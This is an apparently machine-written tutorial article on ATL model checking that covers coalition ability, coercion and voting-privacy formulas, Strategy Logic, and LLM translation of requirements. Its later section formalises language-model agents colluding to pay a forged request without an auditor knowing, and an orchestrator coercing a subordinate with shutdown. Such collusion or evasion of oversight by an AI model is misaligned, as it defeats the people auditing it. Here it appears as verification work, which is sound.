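# Model checking coalition and coercion properties of AI agent systems with alternating-time temporal logic

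## What does it mean to check what a group of agents can force?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about in a system, whatever the other agents do. In model checking, a program takes a finite model of the system and an ATL formula, and exhaustively computes whether the model satisfies the formula. Engineers and logicians use ATL model checking to answer questions such as whether two components of a payment system could release money without a third, or whether a blackmailer could make a voter comply.

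Here, an agent is anything that acts. *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) reviews the properties usually used to define an agent, including autonomy, goals, rationality and intelligence, and treats only acting as essential. A processor therefore counts as an agent, as does a voter, a robot or a language-model agent, meaning a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as tool calls and messages.

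The logic comes from hardware and software design. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (conference paper 1997, full version 2002), starts from a distinction between closed and open systems. A closed system's behaviour depends only on its own state, while an open system interacts with an environment it does not control. Most components meant for use in a larger machine are open. The temporal logics of the time suited closed systems, so the paper proposed ATL for open ones.

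### States, runs and temporal operators

A model has global states and transitions between them. A global state is one combination of the local states of all agents and the values of all shared variables. A run, also called a "path" or "computation", is an infinite sequence of global states in which a transition leads from each state to the next. If a system can stop, its model has a final state with a transition back to itself.

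Take a worker and an approver who handle a single payment request. In each round the worker chooses *submit* or *wait*. At the same moment, without seeing the worker's choice, the approver chooses *sign* or *refuse*. While the request is pending, the two choices lead to these next states:

| | approver: sign | approver: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| worker: submit | paid | blocked |
| worker: wait | pending | pending |

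The only variable is the status of the request, so the model has three global states: pending, paid and blocked. The last two are final. A run from pending either stays there forever or moves to paid or blocked after some number of rounds.

Four temporal operators describe what happens along one run:

- Xφ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds now and in every later state.
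- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds now or in some later state.
- φUψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later point, and φ holds in every state before that point.

F paid, G¬blocked and pending U paid are all true on the run pending, pending, paid, paid and so on. X paid is false on that run because the second state is still pending. The formula pending U paid requires the payment to happen eventually, which the English word "until" does not always imply, so the formula is false on the run that stays pending for ever.

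A model checker decides whether a formula φ holds in a state q of a model M, written M, q ⊨ φ. Even this toy system has infinitely many runs, so no program could check them one by one. The checker instead computes on the system's three states, and its result covers every run, whereas testing covers only a sample. The result applies to the model, however, so someone still has to argue that the model resembles the system.

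### Why "every run" and "some run" are not enough

Computation tree logic (CTL), which dates from 1981, puts a path quantifier in front of each temporal operator. The quantifier A means "on every run from this state", and E means "on some run from this state". In the pending state, EF paid is true because some run reaches payment, but AF paid is false because other runs end in the blocked state or never leave pending.

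Neither verdict attributes the outcome to any agent. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) says that logics of this kind "have no notion of agency" and can express only that something will inevitably happen or that it may possibly happen.

Alur and colleagues gave a practical example of the problem. Engineers had verified a protocol that keeps the memory caches of a multiprocessor machine consistent, and one requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently shut out of a memory cell. They wrote this in CTL as AG(EF read ∧ EF write). For a processor a, the formula guarantees only that all the processors can always cooperate so that a eventually reads and writes. The engineers surely meant something stronger, that a can get access no matter what the others do. In ATL, this is AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write).

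The payment example can be changed to let the worker pay itself whenever it chooses, without changing the truth value of any CTL formula. The new version keeps the three states and all the transitions, but gives the worker three actions (*wait*, *pay* and *spoil*) and leaves the approver with no choice. The runs are the same as before, so an auditor using only A and E could not tell the two systems apart.

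### Concurrent game structures and the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩

To talk about who can do what, the model has to record whose choices lead where. A concurrent game structure does this. All agents choose actions at once, and the joint choice fixes the next state. In the notation that Jamroga uses, it consists of:

- a finite set Agt of agents;
- a set St of global states;
- a set Act of actions;
- a function d, which gives each agent a non-empty set of available actions in each state;
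- a transition function o, which assigns exactly one next state to each state and each tuple of available actions, one action per agent;
- a labelling V, which fixes the basic propositions (such as "paid") that are true in each state.

In the example, o has six entries, the four in the table above and one loop for each final state, where each agent has only an idle action. The function o is deterministic, so if the outcome also depends on a network failure or an outsider, the modeller has to add an agent for it, usually called "environment".

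The formulas of ATL follow the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φUφ

where p is a basic proposition and A is a coalition, that is, any set of agents. Fφ is short for "true U φ", so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ comes for free.

The meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ rests on strategies. A strategy for one agent is a conditional plan that fixes an available action for every situation that may arise. A strategy for a coalition is a tuple of such plans, one per member. Once the coalition A has adopted a strategy s, some runs from state q remain possible and others drop out. Call the remaining set out(q, s). It usually contains many runs, since the agents outside A can still do anything they like. Then:

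A group of agents A can force γ from state q of a model M, written M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, if and only if A has a strategy s such that γ holds on every run in out(q, s). The set out(q, s) contains every run that can occur from q when the agents in A follow s, whatever the other agents do.

The meaning depends on the order of "there is" and "every". Alur and colleagues also describe it as a game. In each round, a protagonist picks the coalition's actions, and an antagonist, who has seen them, picks everyone else's. The coalition can force γ if the protagonist has a strategy that wins against every antagonist. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this as worst-case analysis, in which only "surely winning" counts.

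Here are the verdicts for the payment example in the pending state:

| Formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F paid | false | the approver can refuse every time |
| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩F paid | false | the worker can wait for ever |
| ⟨⟨worker, approver⟩⟩F paid | true | submit and sign |
| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid | true | refuse every time |
| ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩G¬paid | true | wait every time |
| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩F blocked | false | the worker can wait for ever |
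| ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩X¬pending | true | submit |

The two agents can force payment together but not alone, and either one alone can prevent it. The last two rows show powers that the phrase "the approver decides" does not distinguish. The approver can stop the payment but cannot close the request. The worker can force a decision in the next round but cannot control which decision it is.

Coalition operators can also be nested. AG(pending → ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid) is true here, and it means that the approver keeps its veto for as long as the request is pending. ATL does not allow temporal operators to be combined freely under one coalition operator, but the richer logic ATL\* does. For example, the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered) is true when a has one strategy that achieves both goals on every run. The choice of logic considerably affects how a checker searches for strategies and how much computation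 the search needs.

### "Cannot force" does not mean "others can prevent"

When one side cannot force an outcome, the other side cannot always prevent it. In the payment example, the worker cannot force payment and somebody else can stop it, but Alur and colleagues give a small counterexample to the general rule. Two agents each choose between two moves, and p holds in the next state exactly when their choices match. Agent 1 cannot force p, because agent 2 may choose differently, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp is false. Agent 2 cannot prevent p either, because agent 1 may choose the same move, so ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X¬p is also false.

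The gap arises when agents choose simultaneously, so it disappears in turn-based models, where only one agent has a real choice in each state. Because of the gap, a group's power to force an outcome and the other agents' power to prevent it need separate checks.

When agents act simultaneously, whoever builds the model also has to decide who can react to whom within a single round. In another of their examples, a process controls a variable x and its environment controls a variable y. The environment can keep y equal to x forever if it can base y on the new value of x within the same step, but not if it has to set y without knowing that value. Both versions have the same possible runs, so listing the runs would not reveal that the modeller had chosen the wrong one.

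### The empty coalition and the grand coalition

The definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ also allows A to be empty. An empty coalition fixes nobody's choices, so out(q, s) contains every run from q. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩γ is therefore true exactly when γ holds on every run, which is the meaning of CTL's universal quantifier, also written A. The coalition of all agents fixes every choice and leaves a single run, so ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ is equivalent to CTL's existential quantifier, E. ATL therefore contains CTL. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) relies on the same correspondence for a version of ATL with clocks, where a formula can also require a coalition to reach its goal within k time units.

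If AGφ is true, no coalition can force a violation of φ, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬φ is false for every coalition A. This is because any strategy a coalition adopts results in some run of the model, and φ holds throughout every run. In the payment system, AG(blocked → AG¬paid) is true because a blocked request stays blocked. So no coalition can get a blocked request paid, not even the worker and the approver acting together. This single check covers all four coalitions, and with twenty agents it would cover more than a million.

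The reverse direction is weaker than it looks. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge list as a law of the logic that ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ holds exactly when the grand coalition cannot reach ¬φ.

If AGφ fails, all the agents together can break φ, but a smaller group may not be able to. In the payment system, AG¬paid fails even though neither agent can bring about a payment alone. A failed AG check is therefore a reason to examine particular coalitions, but it is not evidence that a dangerous one exists.

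### What agents can see and remember

So far, every agent has known the exact global state. Under imperfect information, an agent cannot tell some global states apart. It can then carry out only uniform strategies, which pick the same action wherever the agent's observations are the same.

Suppose the pending request may be genuine or forged, and the approver cannot tell which. The approver wants never to pay a forged request and never to block a genuine one. It cannot follow the strategy "sign if genuine, refuse if forged", but that strategy meets the definition given earlier, so under standard ATL the approver has the ability to achieve its goal. Jamroga makes the same point with a bank robber who faces a vault with a one-digit code. Under the standard semantics, the robber can open the vault even without knowing the digit, because a strategy that enters the right digit exists.

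Uniformity alone does not fully solve this problem, because a uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. For example, "always sign" is uniform and succeeds if the request happens to be genuine. Jamroga's definition therefore also requires the strategy to succeed from every state that some member of the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. Each member follows a plan based only on its own observations, so if members are to exchange messages, the model needs actions for sending them.

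Under imperfect information, the grand coalition's operator ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ is no longer equivalent to E, because a run may reach a state that no uniform strategy leads to. A is still equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ in all the variants that Jamroga considers. In these variants, AGφ also still implies that no coalition can force a violation of φ, because uniform strategies produce only runs of the model.

A memoryless strategy depends only on the current observation, while a perfect-recall strategy may depend on the whole history of observations. Under perfect information, the choice between them never changes a verdict for plain ATL, but it can change one for ATL\*. For example, if a robot has to choose between cleaning and delivering in a single state, without memory it will choose the same errand every time, so it can never guarantee both. *ATL*AS* (2025), which presents a tool for ATL\*, assumes perfect recall.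 Under imperfect information, memory matters even for plain ATL, since an agent may need to look first and act later on what it saw.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) follows the usual convention of restricting the coalition, but not its opponents, to memoryless strategies. Restricting the opponents too could change a verdict, because they may need memory to defeat a memoryless strategy.

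### Ability and inclination

ATL describes what agents are able to do. It cannot express what they want, what they are inclined to do, or how likely they are to do it. Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, describe the approach as an outside observer's assessment of what agents can guarantee, whether or not their opponents act rationally.

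Their example shows how strict this is. Frank, a prisoner, has a key to his cell and the passwords for both exits. Charlie, a guard inside the prison, can see which exit Frank is heading for and can warn the others, but Frank has bribed him to keep quiet. Frank alone still cannot force an escape, because Charlie could raise the alarm, but Frank and Charlie together can. The bribe changes neither result, although it would matter in practice.

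In the payment system, too, ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F paid is false even if the approver has signed every request for a year and the worker has been paid each time, because the approver can still refuse the next one. ⟨⟨worker, approver⟩⟩F paid is true, which means that the two can force a payment together, but it is not evidence that they will ever collude.

Assumptions about agents' behaviour can only be built into the model. A fairness constraint, for example, excludes runs on which an agent neglects some option forever. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller may grant, deny or delay the request, so the train cannot force its way in. But if we assume that a controller who faces the request infinitely often also grants it infinitely often, the train can force its way in by continuing to ask.

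A cruder way is to delete an action. If the designers are convinced that the approver will never refuse, they can remove *refuse* from its options, and ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F paid becomes true. The checker can't test whether they are right, because it only computes what follows from the actions in the model. Its result doesn't cover an approver that does refuse.

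## How are coalition power and coercion written as formulas?

Requirements about coalitions and coercion are usually first written as English sentences, most of them about what somebody can or cannot do. Dima and Jamroga (2022), in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, sort them roughly into functionality, the ability of authorised users to complete certain tasks, and security, the inability of unauthorised users to complete others. Mistakes are easy to make when translating these sentences into ATL, even though it has operators for both ability and negation. At least one published coercion formula almost certainly doesn't express the intended property.

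### Patterns for coalitions

Let A be the coalition under suspicion and let D, the defenders, be all the other agents. The basic patterns are:

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| A can bring about harm | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm |
| A cannot guarantee harm | ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm |
| The defenders can prevent harm | ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬harm |
| Whenever the alarm sounds, the defenders can still prevent harm | AG(alarm → ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬harm) |
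| a and b can bring about harm together, but neither can alone | ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F harm ∧ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm ∧ ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩F harm |

The literal translation of "the defenders can always prevent it" is AG⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬harm. Because G covers the present state as well as later ones, this formula is false if any run reaches harm. It is therefore true only if harm is impossible even when the defenders do nothing. People who say "always" usually mean the formula in the third row, or the one in the fourth row with some other trigger in place of the alarm.

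The third row implies the second, because if the defenders have a strategy that prevents harm, no strategy of A can force it. The converse fails when agents choose simultaneously, as Alur and colleagues showed with a matching game. Dima and Jamroga use a model in which it also fails over many rounds. Two robots stand at a carriage on a circular track, and in each round both choose whether to push or wait. The carriage moves if exactly one robot pushes and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose harm means that the carriage leaves its starting position. Robot 1 cannot force this, because robot 2 might match its choice every time. Robot 2 cannot prevent it either, because it would have to match choices it has not yet seen.

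If both robots toss coins, the chance that the carriage is still in place after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. So ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm can be true in a system where harm is nearly certain. For a security requirement, the formula to check is usually the defenders' ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬harm.

The last row of the table describes a power that agents have only as a group. Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, in *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability*, illustrate it with two autonomous vehicles at an intersection. Each can drive in or out, and they collide if both are inside and leave at the same moment. Either vehicle can avoid a collision forever by staying out, so neither can force one alone, but the two can force one together.

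The pair can no longer force a collision if neither vehicle can see where the other is. The only memoryless plan that could produce one is for each vehicle to enter when it is outside and leave when it is inside. This works if both start outside, but if one starts inside, they swap places forever. Since neither vehicle can rule out that start, the plan does not meet the definition of ability under imperfect information. The result would be different if the vehicles could tell each other their positions, so a finding that two agents cannot collude depends on which communication channels the modeller gave them.

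ATL can also overstate what a coalition can do. Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* points out that the logic seems to assume perfectly reliable communication among cooperating agents. If two different joint plans would achieve φ, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩φ is true even when a and b have no way to agree on one. If each follows a different plan, they may fail to achieve φ.

Under perfect information, adding members never takes away an ability, so if a formula is false for the largest suspected coalition, it is also false for every smaller coalition within it. This may not hold under imperfect information, because the joint strategy has to succeed from every state that some member considers possible. Adding a member with limited observations can make a true formula false, so the smaller coalitions must be checked separately.

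### Writing down a threat

A coercer c wants a victim v to comply and threatens a penalty. A natural formula for the coercer's power is

⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(finished → (complied ∨ punished))

It means that the coercer has a strategy which guarantees that, once the matter is finished, the victim has either complied or suffered the penalty. The victim's counterpart is the ability to disobey and get away with it:

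⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(finished ∧ ¬complied ∧ ¬punished)

The two formulas cannot both be true, because if both agents followed their winning strategies, the resulting run would have to satisfy two contradictory conditions. But both can be false. Suppose a worker must hide a forbidden action in one of two logs, while a supervisor has time to read only one and can punish only what it finds. If they choose at the same time, neither has a strategy that guarantees the outcome it wants.

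Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, use this pair of formulas in a small voting model. A voter chooses a candidate and then either gives the coercer proof of her vote, such as a photo of the ballot, or refuses. The coercer then punishes her or leaves her alone. Their formula for the coercer is ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G((finish ∧ ¬pun) → vote), which is logically equivalent to the one above, and they explain it as forcing the voter to choose candidate 1 "or else the voter is punished". It is true in their model because the coercer can punish everyone who does not hand over proof of a vote for candidate 1. The voter's counterpart is false.

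They first wrote the coercer's formula with F instead of G and without "finish". They changed it for their experiments because voters in the larger model could wait forever, so no coercer could guarantee that the election would end. The G version is true on runs that never finish, which is harmless here but would matter if the coercer itself could stall the process.

### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

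Slides by Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues for *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* show a similar formula for one voter, one coercer and two candidates:

⟨⟨coercer⟩⟩G(finish → (¬pun ∨ vote))

The slides mark the formula "TRUE" but don't explain it in words. ¬pun ∨ vote means that the coercer punishes the voter only if she voted as told. A coercer who never punishes anyone satisfies this whatever the voter does, while one who carries out the threat violates it, because he punishes somebody who voted for the other candidate.

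The intended reading is clear in the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with the slides. The error in the slides most likely came from mishandling a negation when rewriting (finish ∧ ¬pun) → vote with a disjunction, which should have given finish → (pun ∨ vote). The slides' formula and the intended one are both true in this model, so the model-checking result doesn't reveal the error.

The coercer can also satisfy the corrected formula trivially by punishing everybody, but this gives the voter no reason to obey. A threat has to spare those who comply, and ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(finished → (punished ↔ ¬complied)) adds this condition. The table shows which conditions each strategy guarantees in the small voting model.

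| Condition at the finish | Never punish | Always punish | Punish unless shown proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬punished ∨ complied (the slides) | yes | no | no |
| punished ∨ complied | no | yes | yes |
| punished ↔ ¬complied | no | no | no |

A simple way to find such problems is to delete the action *punish* from the model and check again. A formula about threats should become false, but the one on the slides stays true. The next test is to restore *punish* and delete the option of not punishing. The corrected formula stays true, which exposes its trivial solution. Many checkers can also print the strategy they found, which makes "never punish" easy to spot.

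In the last row of the table, even the sensible threat fails, because the coercer cannot tell an obedient voter who refuses to show her proof from a disobedient one who refuses. He has to punish both or neither, so he will treat one of them wrongly. In practice he ties the penalty to what he knows about the vote, so a formula for his threat has to mention that knowledge.

### What the coercer learns

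The operator K_c stands for "c knows that". K_cφ is true in a state if φ holds in every state that c cannot distinguish from it. With this operator, Jamroga and colleagues describe the threat in two formulas, and one strategy of the coercer satisfies both:

- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬K_c vote → pun): the coercer eventually punishes the voter unless he has learnt that she voted as instructed.
- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(K_c vote → ¬pun): if he learns that she obeyed, he does not punish her.

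Most definitions in the voting literature drop the penalty and ask only what the coercer can find out. A system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted. Tabatabaei and colleagues collected informal definitions of receipt-freeness and coercion resistance from papers on voting security and wrote each as a formula. For a voter v and a candidate i, one common version of receipt-freeness is

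¬⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(voted(v,i) ∧ K_c voted(v,i))

Some papers let the voter cooperate with the coercer throughout the election, so they replace ⟨⟨v⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨c, v⟩⟩. This makes the requirement stronger if the coercer can help produce the evidence, for example by dictating an unusual way to fill in the ballot. Dima and Jamroga strengthen the requirement further: the pair must not be able to let the coercer even narrow the vote down to a smaller set of candidates. A coercer who wants to keep votes away from one candidate only needs to know that the voter didn't choose that candidate.

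Other definitions concern deception. One says that a voter can make the coercer think she obeyed when she did not. Knowledge cannot express this, because an agent can only know what is true, so Tabatabaei and colleagues use a belief operator instead. Another definition says that the voter can vote for i while the coercer never learns that she did not vote for j, the candidate he demanded:

⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(voted(v,i) ∧ G¬K_c¬voted(v,j))

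This formula has a G inside an F under a single coalition operator, so it belongs to ATL\* and not to plain ATL.

One definition requires that the coercer cannot "force" a voter to cast a certain vote and provide a receipt. ATL has no exact equivalent for forcing someone, so the formula approximates it with a joint strategy of the coercer and the voter. This treats the victim as an accomplice, which is a cautious assumption for a privacy requirement but does not describe a threat.

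Selene is a voting protocol that publishes every vote next to a tracking number. A coerced voter can obtain a false number that points to a vote of the kind the coercer demanded. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, in *Model Checking the SELENE E-Voting Protocol in Multi-Agent Logics*, check two powers of a coercer over a group of voters. The weaker power is that he can bring the election to an end in which, if nobody in the group obeyed, he knows that at least one of them disobeyed. With the stronger one, if anybody disobeyed, he can identify at least one culprit:

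⟨⟨Coercer⟩⟩F(finished ∧ (somebody disobeyed → for some v in the group, K_Coercer(v disobeyed)))

For a group of one, the two formulas are equivalent. Neither includes punishment, on the reasoning that a coercer who can identify disobedience knows when to carry out his threat, and that voters would rather evade him than cooperate.

A false verdict here means only that the coercer has no single strategy that works in all circumstances. Jamroga and colleagues warn that this does not show that the system can always defend itself. In some configurations, the coercer could still identify a disobedient voter for nearly half of the ways the other voters might have voted.

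The later paper on Selene by Kurpiewski and colleagues, which has the same title as the slides, covers a voter who can vote several times. Its formula states that the coercer has a strategy such that, if the voter has effectively voted for candidate i after k rounds of revoting, the coercer knows it at the end. The paper's small example also shows how a threat can have no effect. The formula ⟨⟨Coercer⟩⟩F punished is true, but the coercer cannot ensure that the voter ever knows about the punishment, because the voter's local state is the same with or without it. Anyone who models threats should therefore check that the victim can observe the penalty.

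Formulas with knowledge operators can become long. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses the example of a referendum with a single voter, who should be able to vote either way without the coercer knowing which, and proposes a logic that expresses such goals more briefly. The knowledge operator is in principle redundant under the definition of ability used in these studies because, as Tabatabaei and colleagues note, K_aφ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φUφ. The formula φUφ is true exactly when φ holds now, and the coalition operator requires this in every state that a considers possible.

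### When ATL forgets the strategy

ATL is also limited when one agent's options depend on another agent's plan. In a nested formula such as ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G⟨⟨v⟩⟩F safe, the inner part ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F safe holds only if v can eventually reach a safe state whatever c does, even if c departs from the strategy it has just adopted. The formula therefore doesn't express a threat, because a threat is a strategy that the victim has to take as given.

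Strategy Logic solves this by giving strategies names. ∃x means "there is a strategy x", and (a, x) means that agent a follows it until the formula assigns a another one. In a model with only a coercer and a victim, successful coercion can then take this form:

∃x (c, x) [ ∃y (v, y) F(finished ∧ ¬punished) ∧ ∀y (v, y) (F(finished ∧ ¬punished) → F(finished ∧ complied)) ]

The formula means that the coercer has a strategy under which the victim can avoid the penalty, but only by complying. Punishing everyone doesn't satisfy it because the victim can't avoid the penalty, and punishing no one doesn't satisfy it because the victim can avoid the penalty without complying. In the small voting model, the formula is true when x is the strategy "punish unless shown proof", since the voter can avoid the penalty, but only by voting as told and handing over the proof.

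This still doesn't say that the victim will give in. A voter may prefer punishment to a vote for a candidate she despises. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* distinguishes unconditional ability, where a coalition must succeed whatever the others do, from ability that is conditional on the others acting rationally in pursuit of their own goals. The usual tool for the conditional kind is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by switching alone. For two agents with goals γ₁ and γ₂, Strategy Logic can state that one exists:

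∃x ∃y (1, x)(2, y) [ (∃z (1, z) γ₁ → γ₁) ∧ (∃z (2, z) γ₂ → γ₂) ]

If either agent could reach its goal by switching to some strategy z, it reaches the goal already.

In Strategy Logic, the formula can also assign two agents the same strategy, written (1, x)(2, x). In the carriage example, two robots that see the same state and follow the same deterministic strategy always make the same move, so ∀x (1, x)(2, x) G¬harm is true. ATL cannot express this, because its coalition operator means only that some combination of strategies exists. A shared strategy is a natural way to model several copies of one program if they receive the same observations and act deterministically.

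### Two patterns for AI agents

Take a worker w that submits payment requests and an approver p that signs them, both language-model agents, and let *bad* mean that the system has paid a forged request. The collusion pattern is

⟨⟨w, p⟩⟩F bad ∧ ¬⟨⟨w⟩⟩F bad ∧ ¬⟨⟨p⟩⟩F bad

This formula should be true of any working two-person rule in which the worker can submit forgeries, because the rule is meant to stop a single agent from doing the damage, not the pair. If the designers also want protection against collusion, they need another agent, say an auditor d, and other formulas. The formula ⟨⟨d⟩⟩G¬bad is true if the auditor can stop such payments. The ATL\* formula ⟨⟨w, p⟩⟩F(bad ∧ G¬K_d bad) is true if the pair can make one without the auditor ever knowing.

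For coercion, take an orchestrator o, an agent that hands out tasks, and a subordinate s that it can shut down. The orchestrator orders something that the deployment's rules forbid. Let *complied* mean that the subordinate did it, and *stopped* that the orchestrator shut it down. The simple threat formula ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G(finished → (complied ∨ stopped)) is useless here, since any orchestrator with an off switch can satisfy it by stopping every subordinate before the task finishes. These are more informative:

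- ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G(finished → (stopped ↔ ¬complied)): the orchestrator can shut the subordinate down for refusing, and only for that.
- ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F(finished ∧ ¬complied ∧ ¬stopped): the subordinate can refuse and stay in operation.
- ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F(¬complied ∧ K_h ordered): the subordinate can make sure that a human supervisor h learns of the order before it has complied.

The first formula would also describe ordinary supervision if the order were legitimate. It is about coercion only because of what *complied* means. The formula also doesn't show whether the prospect of being shut down influences a language model's choices, which would have to be tested by experiments on the model.

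### From English to ATL by language model

People who know a deployment well often can't write ATL. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write it for them. Two experts wrote 1,100 pairs of an English requirement and its ATL or ATL\* translation, and three annotators reviewed them. Many of the English requirements are ambiguous or leave something out on purpose. One is that a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base "and the rover can too", so the translator has to infer what the rover can do.

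On 218 held-out requirements, GPT-5.4 translated 69.4% correctly from instructions alone and 85.6% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Qwen-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 46.3% to 84.4% after training on 765 of the pairs, also with examples in the prompt. With so few test items, the difference between the two best results could be due to chance.

Untrained small models often made gross errors, such as writing the path quantifier A where a coalition belonged. After training, most of the remaining errors were about which agents have the ability. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it as a team, and the dataset requires both formulas. On the 31 test sentences like this, GPT-5.4 scored 68% and the trained Qwen-Coder-7B scored 63%, while two of the smaller trained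 models scored about 30%.

This kind of error is serious for coalition properties. For example, the requirement "the worker and the approver cannot release a payment" can mean that neither can do so alone or that they cannot do so together. In the payment system from the previous section, the first reading is true and the second is false. If a translator used the first reading without flagging the ambiguity, the system would pass the check even though the two can collude.

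The accuracy figures are estimates, because the language model Llama-3.3-70B judged whether translations that differed from the reference had the same meaning. Its labels matched those of human experts in 82% of 598 audited cases. GPT-5.4's labels matched in only 57%, largely because it rejected harmless name changes, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged".

The dataset contains no knowledge operators or Strategy Logic, so it doesn't cover most of the coercion formulas above. Aruta and colleagues have built their translator into VITAMIN, a model checker for strategic logics, which parses each formula before checking it. The parser catches malformed output, but a misplaced negation like the one on the voting slides would pass because the resulting formula is well formed.

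## How does a checker search for a strategy, and what does the search cost?

When every agent sees the whole global state, a model checker can find a strategy by working backwards from the goal, one round at a time. This takes time proportional to the size of the model. When agents see only part of the state, this method can give wrong answers, so the checker has to search among whole strategies instead, which can take exponentially longer. If the agents also have unlimited memory, no program can decide every case.

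### Working backwards from the goal

The method repeats a single operation, which computes Pre_A(Z), the set of states in which a coalition A can force the next state into a set of states Z. A can force this if its members have available actions that lead into Z whatever the other agents do. In each state, the checker goes through A's joint choices and discards every choice that would let the other agents bring about a next state outside Z. If at least one choice remains, the state belongs to Pre_A(Z).

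Alur and colleagues use this operation to decide ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ. The checker starts with Z₀, the set of states in which φ holds, and then computes

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∪ Pre_A(Zᵢ)

After i steps, the set contains every state from which A can reach φ within i rounds. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, the checker starts from the same set but removes states:

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∩ Pre_A(Zᵢ)

Here Zᵢ contains the states from which A can keep φ true now and for the next i rounds. Both computations stop at a fixpoint, a set that the next step leaves unchanged. The formula holds in exactly the states in that set. Both computations always reach a fixpoint because the first sequence only grows, the second only shrinks, and the model has finitely many states. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φUψ, the checker starts from the states where ψ holds and adds only states where φ holds.

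In the payment system from the first section, the worker submits or waits, the approver signs or refuses, and the request is pending, paid or blocked. Four formulas give these sets:

| Formula | Z₀ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Verdict in pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨worker, approver⟩⟩F paid | paid | paid, pending | paid, pending | true |
| ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F paid | paid | paid | paid | false |
| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid | pending, blocked | pending, blocked | pending, blocked | true |
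| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G pending | pending | none | none | false |

In the first row, the checker adds pending to the set because "submit and sign" leads straight to paid. It never adds blocked, which leads only to itself. In the second row, the worker cannot force the next state to be paid, because the approver can answer *submit* with *refuse*, and *wait* leads back to pending. In the last row, the checker removes pending because the worker can leave it by submitting, whether the approver signs or refuses.

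The computation also produces the strategy. When a state joins the set for an F formula, the checker can record the joint choice that brought it in. For a G formula, it records a choice that keeps the next state inside the final set. Both strategies use one choice per state, so they need no memory. This is why memory never changes the verdict on a plain ATL formula under full information.

The checker uses the same method for nested formulas. For AG(pending → ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid), it first computes the states that satisfy the inner coalition formula, which are the two states pending and blocked. It then treats the inner formula as a basic proposition that is true in those states.

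Alur and colleagues show that the whole check takes time O(m·ℓ), where m is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. The payment system has six transitions, one for each joint choice in each state. But m grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with three actions each have 3²⁰ joint choices in a single state, about 3.5 billion. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge point out in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* that the check counts as efficient only if the number of agents is fixed. They cite a result by Jamroga and Dix that the problem for concurrent game structures is complete for Σ₂P, a class that contains NP, when the number of agents is part of the input.

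Fairness constraints also increase the running time. With w constraints that each exclude only runs on which an agent forever neglects an option that stays available, checking takes O(m²·w³·ℓ) time. The controller at the railway crossing needs a stronger constraint, because the train's request may come and go. With w constraints of this stronger kind, the bound is m^O(w)·ℓ, so each additional constraint can multiply the running time by a power of the model's size.

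### Two requests that look alike

The forged requests from the first section show where the method breaks down. Suppose that, from a start state, the worker sends either a genuine or a forged request, and the two look alike to the approver. Its choice then leads to these states:

| State | approver: sign | approver: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| genuine | correct | wrong |
| forged | wrong | correct |

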